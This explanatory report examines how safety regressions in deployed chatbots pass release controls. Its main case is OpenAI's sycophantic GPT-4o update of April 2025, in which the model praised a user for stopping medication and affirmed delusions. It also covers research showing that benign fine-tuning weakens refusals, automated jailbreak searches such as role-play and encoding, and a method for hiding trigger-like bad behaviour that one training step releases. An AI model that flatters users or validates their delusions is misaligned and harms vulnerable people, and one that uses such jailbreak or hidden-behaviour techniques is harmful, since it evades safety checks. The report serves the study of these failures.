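# How safety regressions in deployed language models get past developers' release controls

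## What a deployed model is made of and how it is changed

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude combines a language model, which writes the text, with standing instructions, safety filters, serving software, stored memories, tools and an app. Developers keep changing all of these while people are using them. Most changes improve the product or go unnoticed, but occasionally one makes the chatbot more likely to produce harmful content than the previous version, and the developer learns of this only after release. Engineers call a change for the worse a regression, and the controls meant to stop regressions differ from part to part.

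### The parts and who changes them

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how likely each next word is. Developers set them in two phases. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a general text predictor, and post-training turns that predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second phase in unusual detail. OpenAI first trains the model on example answers written by people or other models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals (whether they are correct, safe and liked by users), and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

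Research teams do this work often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after its launch in May 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the everyday "Instant" models on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026. Every answer depends on the weights, so a new round of post-training can alter anything users read, from the tone of a greeting to the refusal of a dangerous request.

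The system prompt is far easier to change. It is plain-language text that the developer places before every conversation, and product staff can rewrite it without retraining the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the prompt in its apps, but those updates do not reach the API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found new rules on song lyrics, cartoon characters, illegal drugs and the length of answers. His archive also holds two revisions of the prompt for an older model, Opus 4, that came without a new version of the model.

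Safety filters check users' messages and the model's answers. Some look for banned words or sensitive data, and others use a second language model. For example, Google Cloud offers customers a design in which a fast, cheap model checks each message against written policies. Safety teams adjust these filters without a published schedule, often in response to what they observe after a launch. Loosening a filter lets through answers that the model was already producing, while tightening it also blocks harmless answers.

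The serving stack is the software and hardware that run the model and route requests to it. Infrastructure engineers change it continually, mostly to improve speed and reduce cost. A fault in the serving code can change the text, because the model only produces probabilities and the code picks each word at random from the likely ones. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in August and September 2025 that harmed quality, not safety. One could put Thai characters in the middle of an answer to an English question. Another sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after engineers made a routine change to how they distributed requests across servers.

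Memory and tools add text to the model's input, such as notes from earlier chats, search results or the contents of an inbox. Product teams add these features, and each comes with its own instructions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt, its reply described additional instructions for memory, search and file creation that follow the core prompt when those features are on. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, so outsiders cannot check much of what the model receives.

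Product features and settings change fastest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have entries for 14 days in October 2026, covering changes from a payment method in Vietnam to GPT-6, the new model for ordinary chats. Changing a setting can also affect a model's answers. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long its GPT-5.2 Thinking model reasoned, and accidentally shortened the "Extended" option for users who wanted more thought too. It restored that option on 4 February. Reasoning time also matters for safety testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a published safety report) for that August's models, the company runs its content-safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because most conversations use that setting.

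### One change, from proposal to rollback

In mid-2025 OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to improve the length of its answers. On 6 June, less than a week later, the company withdrew the snapshot because its automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags, which mark text that may break the rules. The release note is one sentence long, so any account of the steps in between has to rely on common practice and the pipeline that OpenAI had described for ChatGPT a month earlier.

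A change of this kind starts as a proposal with a written purpose, which should catch edits that have no clear aim or that affect more than their author intended. The proposal then goes through change approval, in which named people must review and accept the change before it goes live. This should catch mistakes the author overlooked. Approval is often least formal for everyday content. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company accepts or rejects risks from cyberattacks, weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, but these categories don't cover an assistant that gives bad answers about self-harm.

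The team then trains a candidate and runs offline tests, which use stored or simulated conversations and should catch known kinds of failure before users encounter them. Some are blocking evaluations, which stop the release if the candidate fails. In early 2025 OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while its tests for invented facts and deception mainly tracked progress. Other offline tests are regression tests, which give the same inputs to the candidate and the current version. OpenAI uses them to check that its GPT-6 Astra model resists jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives safety results as changes in score and includes a line for unjustified refusals, without which a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

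After the offline tests, experienced staff talk with the candidate at length. These sessions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", are meant to catch odd behavior that nobody has written a test for. An A/B test then gives some users the candidate and others the current version, to catch changes that users dislike or that alter how they use the product. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. All of these measure satisfaction, and a user can be satisfied with a harmful answer.

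If the results are good, the developer releases the update in stages to a growing share of users, starting with a small "canary" group. This should catch faults that appear only in real traffic while few people are exposed to them. Monitoring continues afterwards and should catch whatever the earlier steps missed. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, its own employees, user feedback, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. The last step, rollback, returns users to an earlier version and should end any harm that the other steps failed to prevent. Rolling back the ChatGPT update of April 2025 took about a day.

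Monitoring was the step that worked for the o4-mini snapshot. The case is useful because nobody had intended to change the model's safety. However, the evidence is less clear than it looks, because OpenAI did not say how many of the flagged answers were harmful, and a change in answer length alone can affect how much text is flagged.

The pipeline now has earlier gates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an evaluation of its alignment, roughly whether it behaves as its developer intends, before OpenAI's own staff may use it.

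### What counts as a content-safety regression

A content-safety regression is a change after which a deployed system produces harmful or disallowed content more often than the previous version did. Most published tests measure only the model, whose rate of harmful output can change differently from that of the whole system.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the company's new everyday model with the previous one on deliberately difficult conversations. The share of answers free of disallowed gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703, and the share free of disallowed sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806. Both drops were statistically significant. OpenAI tested the model without its surrounding safeguards, then released it with an additional system-level measure to keep graphic erotic content from users. The deployed system may therefore not have regressed on sexual content, even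 though the model did. For gore, the card mentions extra protection only for users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18, so a regression for adults is more likely.

The opposite uncertainty arose in August 2026. OpenAI simulated long conversations with difficult users and found that 0.901 of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages about self-harm were acceptable, compared with 0.967 for the model it replaced. This drop was also significant. But in live experiments, the company observed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. Scores for the same model can also change. GPT-5.5 Instant's score on gore had been 0.703 but was 0.604 in the August card. OpenAI warns that its graders and datasets change over time, so a fair comparison needs both versions in the same round of tests.

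Three other things resemble a content-safety regression. One is a loss of quality. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the line four days after shipping it. Nobody received harmful content, but the same line would be a safety regression if it made a general assistant leave the warning out of an answer about mixing two medicines.

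A safeguard may also have been weak all along. OpenAI reports that on difficult test conversations about eating disorders, graded by the stricter standards for teenagers, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.637 at launch, 0.657 after its May update and 0.635 after its June update. The problem was about as bad before the June update, so a bad answer in late June would not necessarily have been caused by that update, and a test that only compared the June version with the May version would have shown little wrong.

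A regression is hardest to distinguish from a deliberate loosening of policy. When a developer decides to permit more, it changes what counts as disallowed, so a rise in the newly permitted content reflects a choice, whether good or bad. An automated summary that Willison published of the changes from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 notes that the new prompt drops explicit rules against fostering dependency, such as a rule against inviting the user to keep talking. The same revision has the model decline to give specific dosing protocols for illegal drugs. Anthropic may have decided that the dependency rules were too strict. Or it may have found that the new model behaved well without them, in which case removing them loosened nothing. If that finding was wrong, the change would be a regression, even though it would look like a deliberate edit to the prompt. The prompt's text alone doesn't show which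 of these happened. Finding out requires the developer's reasons and a measurement of the model's answers before and after the change.

### Why ordinary software practice transfers only partly

Code review, canaries, staged rollouts and rollbacks all come from ordinary software engineering, and they remain useful here. Testing is where the comparison weakens.

A conventional program should give the same result every time a test runs it on the same input. A language model's answers vary because the serving code picks words at random. During one of the 2025 faults, Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on unrelated conditions such as whether debugging tools were on. A single passed test is therefore weak evidence. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in a thousand tries, a tester who runs that prompt a hundred times will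 see no harmful answer about nine times out of ten. Google tells readers of its model card to expect variation in its automated safety results.

Testers also lack a complete specification. Nobody has written down the correct answer to every message a distressed person might send, whereas a payroll program has a correct output for every employee. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of intended behaviour, which it revised in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. The October revision extended the section on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania. Testers working from the September version of that section had no guidance on these signs. Developers can struggle to say what an update has changed. In August 2024 OpenAI told users that they tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o. It said it would have liked to explain exactly how the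 responses differed, but that measuring such differences was still a research problem.

A small change to a model can affect its behaviour everywhere. All of a model's behaviour comes from the same weights, whereas engineers divide ordinary programs into modules so that a change to one leaves the rest alone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit came from training for "Nerdy", an optional personality, in which a reward signal had favoured metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. The remaining third appeared in responses to users who had not chosen it, because further training had spread the habit to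 other modes. The effects of a reward for shorter answers could spread in the same way, so a team that has changed only the length of answers still needs to test how the model responds to someone in crisis.

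## The ChatGPT update of April 2025, step by step

A reward signal also contributed to the best-documented case of a harmful update passing a developer's release controls. In late April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy. It sometimes endorsed delusions and dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in a short post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in the longer post of 2 May that describes how the company trains and tests updates.

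### What changed in training

OpenAI builds an update like this one from many small adjustments to the training process. Its staff test the adjustments separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it for launch. The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

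One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post, the company said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI had also seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

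This explanation is plausible, but neither post reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The system prompt, which is separate from the model's weights, may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's longer post does not mention this.

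### What users saw

In its release note of 25 April, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better choices about which memories to save, and "subtle changes" that would guide conversations toward productive outcomes. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

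Other answers were dangerous. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking "your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another user wrote that, after an hour of conversation, the model was insisting that they were a divine messenger.

Flattery such as praise for a bad café only lowers the quality of a model's answers, but praise for someone who has stopped their medication during an apparent psychosis is harmful content. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. Neither post gives the rate of harmful answers for the updated model or the previous version.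 The public examples come from users' own reports, which show what kind of harm occurred but not how often.

### How the update passed each check

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. They covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, but no launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that the model should not be sycophantic. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and "mirroring", in which a model echoes the user, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

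The safety evaluations could not fill this gap, because most of them concerned malicious users. A typical test sends the model a request for something forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon, and checks that it refuses. A user who says they have stopped taking their medication has not requested anything forbidden, and refusing to talk to them would be a poor answer. The harm comes from the model's approval, so a model can refuse every weapons request and still respond harmfully to this user. OpenAI did test answers to questions about suicide and health, which are closer to this case, but those tests did not stop the update either. The company reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, for frontier models and risky new products, and it regarded this update as fairly subtle.

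According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had created many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

That A/B test result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and the tests also measured those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and testing. Return visits are a similarly weak measure, since a person may come back every day because the chatbot always agrees with them.

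Only the hands-on testing produced a warning, and accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its internal testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The newspaper reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results. They still differ on whether the people who approved the launch overrode a vague unease, as OpenAI describes, or a specific and correct diagnosis, as the newspaper does.

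### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and a good A/B test "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. In the longer post, OpenAI called this "the wrong call" and said the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measurements. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the evaluations and A/B tests.

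The rules at the time help explain the decision. OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour was less robust and less formal than its review of the risks it already tracked. Nobody had a measure of sycophancy to weigh against the good results.

Commercial aims may have mattered too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team behind ChatGPT, and that HH improved it. OpenAI's spokesperson told them that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Neither post says how much return visits counted in the decision.

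### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It then spent two days monitoring early use, internal signals and users' feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.

A prompt could only partly correct the model's sycophancy. In The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin argues that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is embedded in its weights. OpenAI later agreed in part, describing system prompts in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) as having a more limited effect than changes to post-training.

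The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took around 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the older version back first, and paying users got it back on 29 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the update had been live for all of them for about three days when the rollback began.

The version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. After the rollback, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. If OpenAI had restored an earlier version, it would have lost the gains in mathematics, science and coding that GG had brought.

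Later measurements support this account. Before launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on some users and found it 69% less sycophantic than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75% less with paying users. Months after the rollback, then, GPT-4o was three to four times as sycophantic as its replacement.

### The promised reforms and what became of them

In the post of 2 May OpenAI promised to:

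- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block the launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if it cannot measure them exactly and the A/B test looks good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improve its offline and A/B tests generally;
- let volunteers try some updates first, in an "alpha" phase;
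- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least for its next major model, GPT-5. In an offline test on conversations designed to resemble real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training, which makes the offline result less independent, since a model can learn to satisfy a particular grader. The live comparison is stronger evidence because it used a random sample of answers to real users.

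Sycophancy then became harder to track from outside OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published that November, gives no sycophancy score, although the new everyday model was meant to be more conversational. There is no section on sycophancy in the system card for the August 2026 models or in the safety and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the results. The company also now tests how its models respond to users who show signs of delusions, which may cover the most dangerous part of the problem.

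In May 2025 OpenAI said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process, and GPT-5 launched in August without a test for it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, introduced one test for emotional reliance and another for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. When OpenAI ran both tests on the August model, only 27.3% of its answers were acceptable in the mental-health test and 50.7% in the emotional-reliance test. An update released on 3 October scored 92.6% and 97.6%. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models had handled badly, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. They do show that OpenAI had released a model with much better sycophancy scores but a serious weakness that no launch test measured.

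It is unclear whether a behavioural concern can now block a launch. Before releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI ran the new tests and found that the everyday model did slightly worse than its predecessor on both mental health and emotional reliance. Early live measurements suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating. It made a similar choice in August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm in offline tests but not in live tests. In both cases OpenAI disclosed a weakness that it could not have measured in April 2025. Neither release was stopped, though a blocked update might never become public.

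OpenAI describes the alignment evaluations that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before wider internal use as "blocking". But they applied to Astra's use as a coding agent, and OpenAI introduced them as part of stronger controls on cyber risk, which is a different problem from a chatbot flattering its users.

OpenAI's record on announcing updates is mixed. Its release notes now cover small changes, including a March 2026 update that reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". But the notes first mentioned the o4-mini snapshot withdrawn in June 2025 when OpenAI announced its removal, about five weeks after the promise. OpenAI listed known limitations for a voice update that same month, but its notes on the everyday model's February, March and May 2026 updates describe improvements and list no behavioural limitations. Those notes also don't mention an alpha phase for volunteers, and no public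 document shows how much weight OpenAI now gives hands-on testing.

### Criticism and OpenAI's defence

In July 2025 a Georgetown Law brief objected that outsiders could not verify the reforms. OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes, without technical details or an independent check. The brief, whose authors include former chief technologists of two US consumer protection agencies, asked who had authorised the release, how the update had scored on internal safety measures and what score it had needed. It also asked how OpenAI had told users that they had received answers the company itself said raised safety concerns.

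The brief also connects the failure to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and to cuts in the time and resources for safety testing, reported by the Financial Times. That link is circumstantial. OpenAI described a missing test and an overruled warning, and more time would not necessarily have fixed either.

Some answers may come through legal channels. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. The subpoena does not establish wrongdoing.

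In OpenAI's defence, the company recognised the fault within two days of completing the rollout, reduced it that night and started the rollback the next day. Willison found OpenAI's first post "relatively thin", but he compared its later, more detailed account to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI also argues that no set of tests can predict every problem, and that real-world use helps reveal subtle changes in tone and style.

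This defence works best for faults that users can easily see. HH's flattery was so crude that people mocked it publicly, but GG had been the default for four weeks without a rollback. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

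The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some of the crises lasted weeks or months, so an update that was live for a few days cannot explain them all. Developers who rely on complaints may also miss such cases, because a user who believes a sycophantic chatbot has little reason to report it.

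## Why training for one aim can weaken safety behaviour

Training changes that each look harmless can do harm together, as OpenAI suspects happened in its April 2025 update. One reason is how developers combine reward signals. Another is that a model's refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of its behaviour, so training for an unrelated purpose can weaken those refusals. In both cases, the people making the change may have no reason to think it affects safety.

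### How a mix of rewards can tip

A developer that trains with several reward signals can combine them in a weighted sum, multiplying each signal's score by its weight and adding the results. Training then favours the answer with the higher sum.

Take an invented example in which a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has a share *w* of the weight, the totals are:

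- candid: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.7 − 0.2*w*
- flattering: 0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.4 + 0.5*w*

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.7*w* is greater than 0.3, or when approval has more than about 43% of the weight. Suppose one team adds a reward for thumbs-up ratings and another adds a reward for grateful replies. Both reward approval, and each takes 25 percentage points of weight from the main reward.

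| Changes made | Approval's share | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Either one | 25% | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| Both | 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Training still favours the candid answer with either change alone, but favours flattery with both. Each team could therefore test its own change properly and correctly find no problem. Only a test of the combined candidate would reveal the flip, although a single change already gives some warning by cutting the candid answer's lead from 0.30 to 0.125.

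In real training, the weight on approval at which a model starts to flatter differs from prompt to prompt. As that weight increased, flattery would spread gradually from one kind of conversation to another.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment with a reward for answers likely to receive a "Love" reaction from users. The researchers trained three candidate models identically except for the weight on this reward, which was 0%, 10% or 30%. Average helpfulness fell further as the weight increased, while safety scores fell by a similar amount at 10% and 30%. The researchers considered the 10% candidate a healthy balance. That may be reasonable if the drop in safety is small and similar across subjects, but an average can hide a large drop on a few sensitive ones.

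A reward can also change a model's behaviour in conversations where the developer never applied it, as happened with the goblin metaphors. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI's audit found that the reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that learned behaviours stay "neatly scoped" to the condition that produced them. It also said that no failing evaluation or odd training metric had pointed to the cause.

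### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to teach it a company's style or a specialist task. The model may refuse fewer harmful requests afterwards, even if the examples contain nothing harmful. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues first reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023).

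Training for one aim can weaken safety behaviour mainly because it preserves only the behaviour it rewards. Each step adjusts the model's weights to make the example answers more likely. If every example shows an instruction followed by a direct answer, the model becomes more likely to answer directly, and nothing in the data penalises it for answering dangerous instructions.

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it much more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most versions were trained on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and used another language model to judge whether it complied. In 84 of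 the 138 versions, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the requests, while its versions with weakened refusals complied with 34% to 84%.

Training on general instructions weakened refusals the most. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, it began to plan the robbery. After the same amount of training on school maths problems instead, it still refused. But the same maths problems raised compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points in another model, OLMo-2-13B. Runs that differed only in their random seed, which determines the order of examples and other random choices, produced compliance rates up to 26 percentage points apart. A developer who repeats a training run therefore has to test the new model, even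 if the data and method are unchanged.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refuses less often may have lost this distinction, or it may still make it but act on it less often. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to separate the two kinds of request in the original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

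At the end of the user's request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version of the model, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. But just before the first word of the answer, harmful requests had become more similar to harmless ones, and this shift was larger in versions that refused less. Fine-tuning thus seems to weaken the connection between recognising harm and refusing, while leaving the recognition in place. This evidence is correlational, because a probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it. The probe was also less accurate on requests from other sources.

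Maths was far more damaging in a different experiment. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 maths problems. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, was then 66.0%, compared with 46.4% after fine-tuning on Python code instead and 6.2% after film reviews. The model had learned to refuse from a fairly small set of examples and went through the maths problems three times, which may explain why the two experiments' results differ. Together, they give little support to the idea that some subjects are safe to train on.

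The form of a training example may affect safety more than its subject. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the gradient of each example in a set of harmless instructions, which is roughly how strongly the example pushes the weights to change. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples at a time. Attacks on the model succeeded 2.1% of the time before this training, 5.8% after training on examples with mid-sized gradients and 18.4% after training on those with the largest. Many of the large-gradient examples had very short target answers, where a chat model would normally write several sentences. Training on them also made the model's output more like that of the plain text predictor it had been before post-training.

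The results from Cao and colleagues show that inspecting the training data for harmful content is not enough to establish that an update is safe. The percentages do not predict what would happen to ChatGPT or Claude, because the models were small and most of the fine-tuning included no safety examples. Commercial developers can include safety data and safety rewards in every round of post-training. Cao and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning.

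### Newer versions are not always safer

Two studies that put several generations of models through the same procedure found that newer generations were not always safer than older ones, which suggests that safety depends on more than developers' experience. Both studies compare separate model releases rather than small updates, so the differences between versions have many possible causes.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested models that accept images as well as text. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of which included an image, to draw out content about illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and later to their successors: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Human raters, who did not know which model had written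 an answer, gave 82,256 ratings of harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

GPT-4o produced harmful content for 6.7% of the prompts with images and 4.3% of the text-only prompts, while GPT-5 did so for 27.4% and 26.2%. The Claude models' rates rose from below 3% to between 19% and 20%. Pixtral improved but remained the most harmful family, and Qwen's rates barely changed.

The size of these changes is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Its summary reports an overall rise of 8% for the GPT models, despite a 4% fall on text prompts, and a rise of 10% for Claude. The rates for the individual models imply rises of about 21 points for GPT, on both kinds of prompt, and at least 16 for Claude. Both sets of figures show GPT and Claude getting worse overall, but only the summary shows GPT improving on text. The group of raters also shrank from 17 people to 12 between the two phases.

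Part of the increase probably reflects a choice by the developers. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often. A model that attempts more answers has more chances to write something harmful, but it may also help more people with legitimate questions. Ford and colleagues used only adversarial prompts, so their results cannot show whether that benefit outweighs the added risk.

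In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models with an automated attacker. The attacker started from 400 harmful requests and repeatedly altered them, for example by adding a role-play or encoding the text, and kept the most successful version of each type of attack. Mitra ran this search three times against each model. An attack counted as successful if a small language model judged the answer to be harmful and not a refusal.

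| Attack success rate | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests, unaltered | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| After the automated search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Search: cybercrime only | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Search: misinformation only | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. Gemma 4 was the safest overall, but it was far more likely to write misinformation than the first two generations, a difference that the total score alone would not have shown a developer.

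Three runs per model are too few for statistical significance, and Mitra claims none. The use of a small model as judge is another weakness. A larger model agreed with 34 of its 46 "harmful" labels, and overall agreement between the two on harmfulness was weak. The tested models also grew from 7 to 31 billion weights, so generation and size changed together. Mitra suggests that adding image input disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but acknowledges that changes in training data or methods could explain the result equally well.

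Mitra replayed attacks developed against the other generations, and only 4.5% to 6.7% succeeded against Gemma 3, compared with 33.7% of those developed against Gemma 3 itself. A developer who tests a candidate only with stored jailbreaks may therefore see a low failure rate on a model that has become easier to attack. Stored attacks can confirm that known vulnerabilities remain fixed, but finding new ones requires developing new attacks against the candidate.

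### Why a passed test does not cover the next update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even thorough black-box testing, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs, cannot justify skipping the full tests after a small update. Two models can give the same answer to every possible question and still react differently to the same training step.

Two models that behave identically can respond differently to the same training, as a toy model with two weights shows. The model multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 10 for every input, so no input can distinguish the two versions. Suppose each version is then trained for one step to raise its output on an input of 1. Training changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the output, which here equals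 the other weight. If the step adds 0.01 times the effect, the first version's weights both become 1.01 and its output rises from 1 to 1.02. The second version's weights become 0.2 and 10.001, and its output doubles from 1 to 2.00.

Bakman and colleagues multiply the weights in one layer of a neural network by a matrix and those in the next layer by its inverse. This leaves the network's answers unchanged but alters how it responds to training. By choosing the matrix, they can make the network produce a particular forbidden answer after one training step on any data they choose, however harmless. The amount of bad behaviour that a network can hide this way grows with its number of spare weights.

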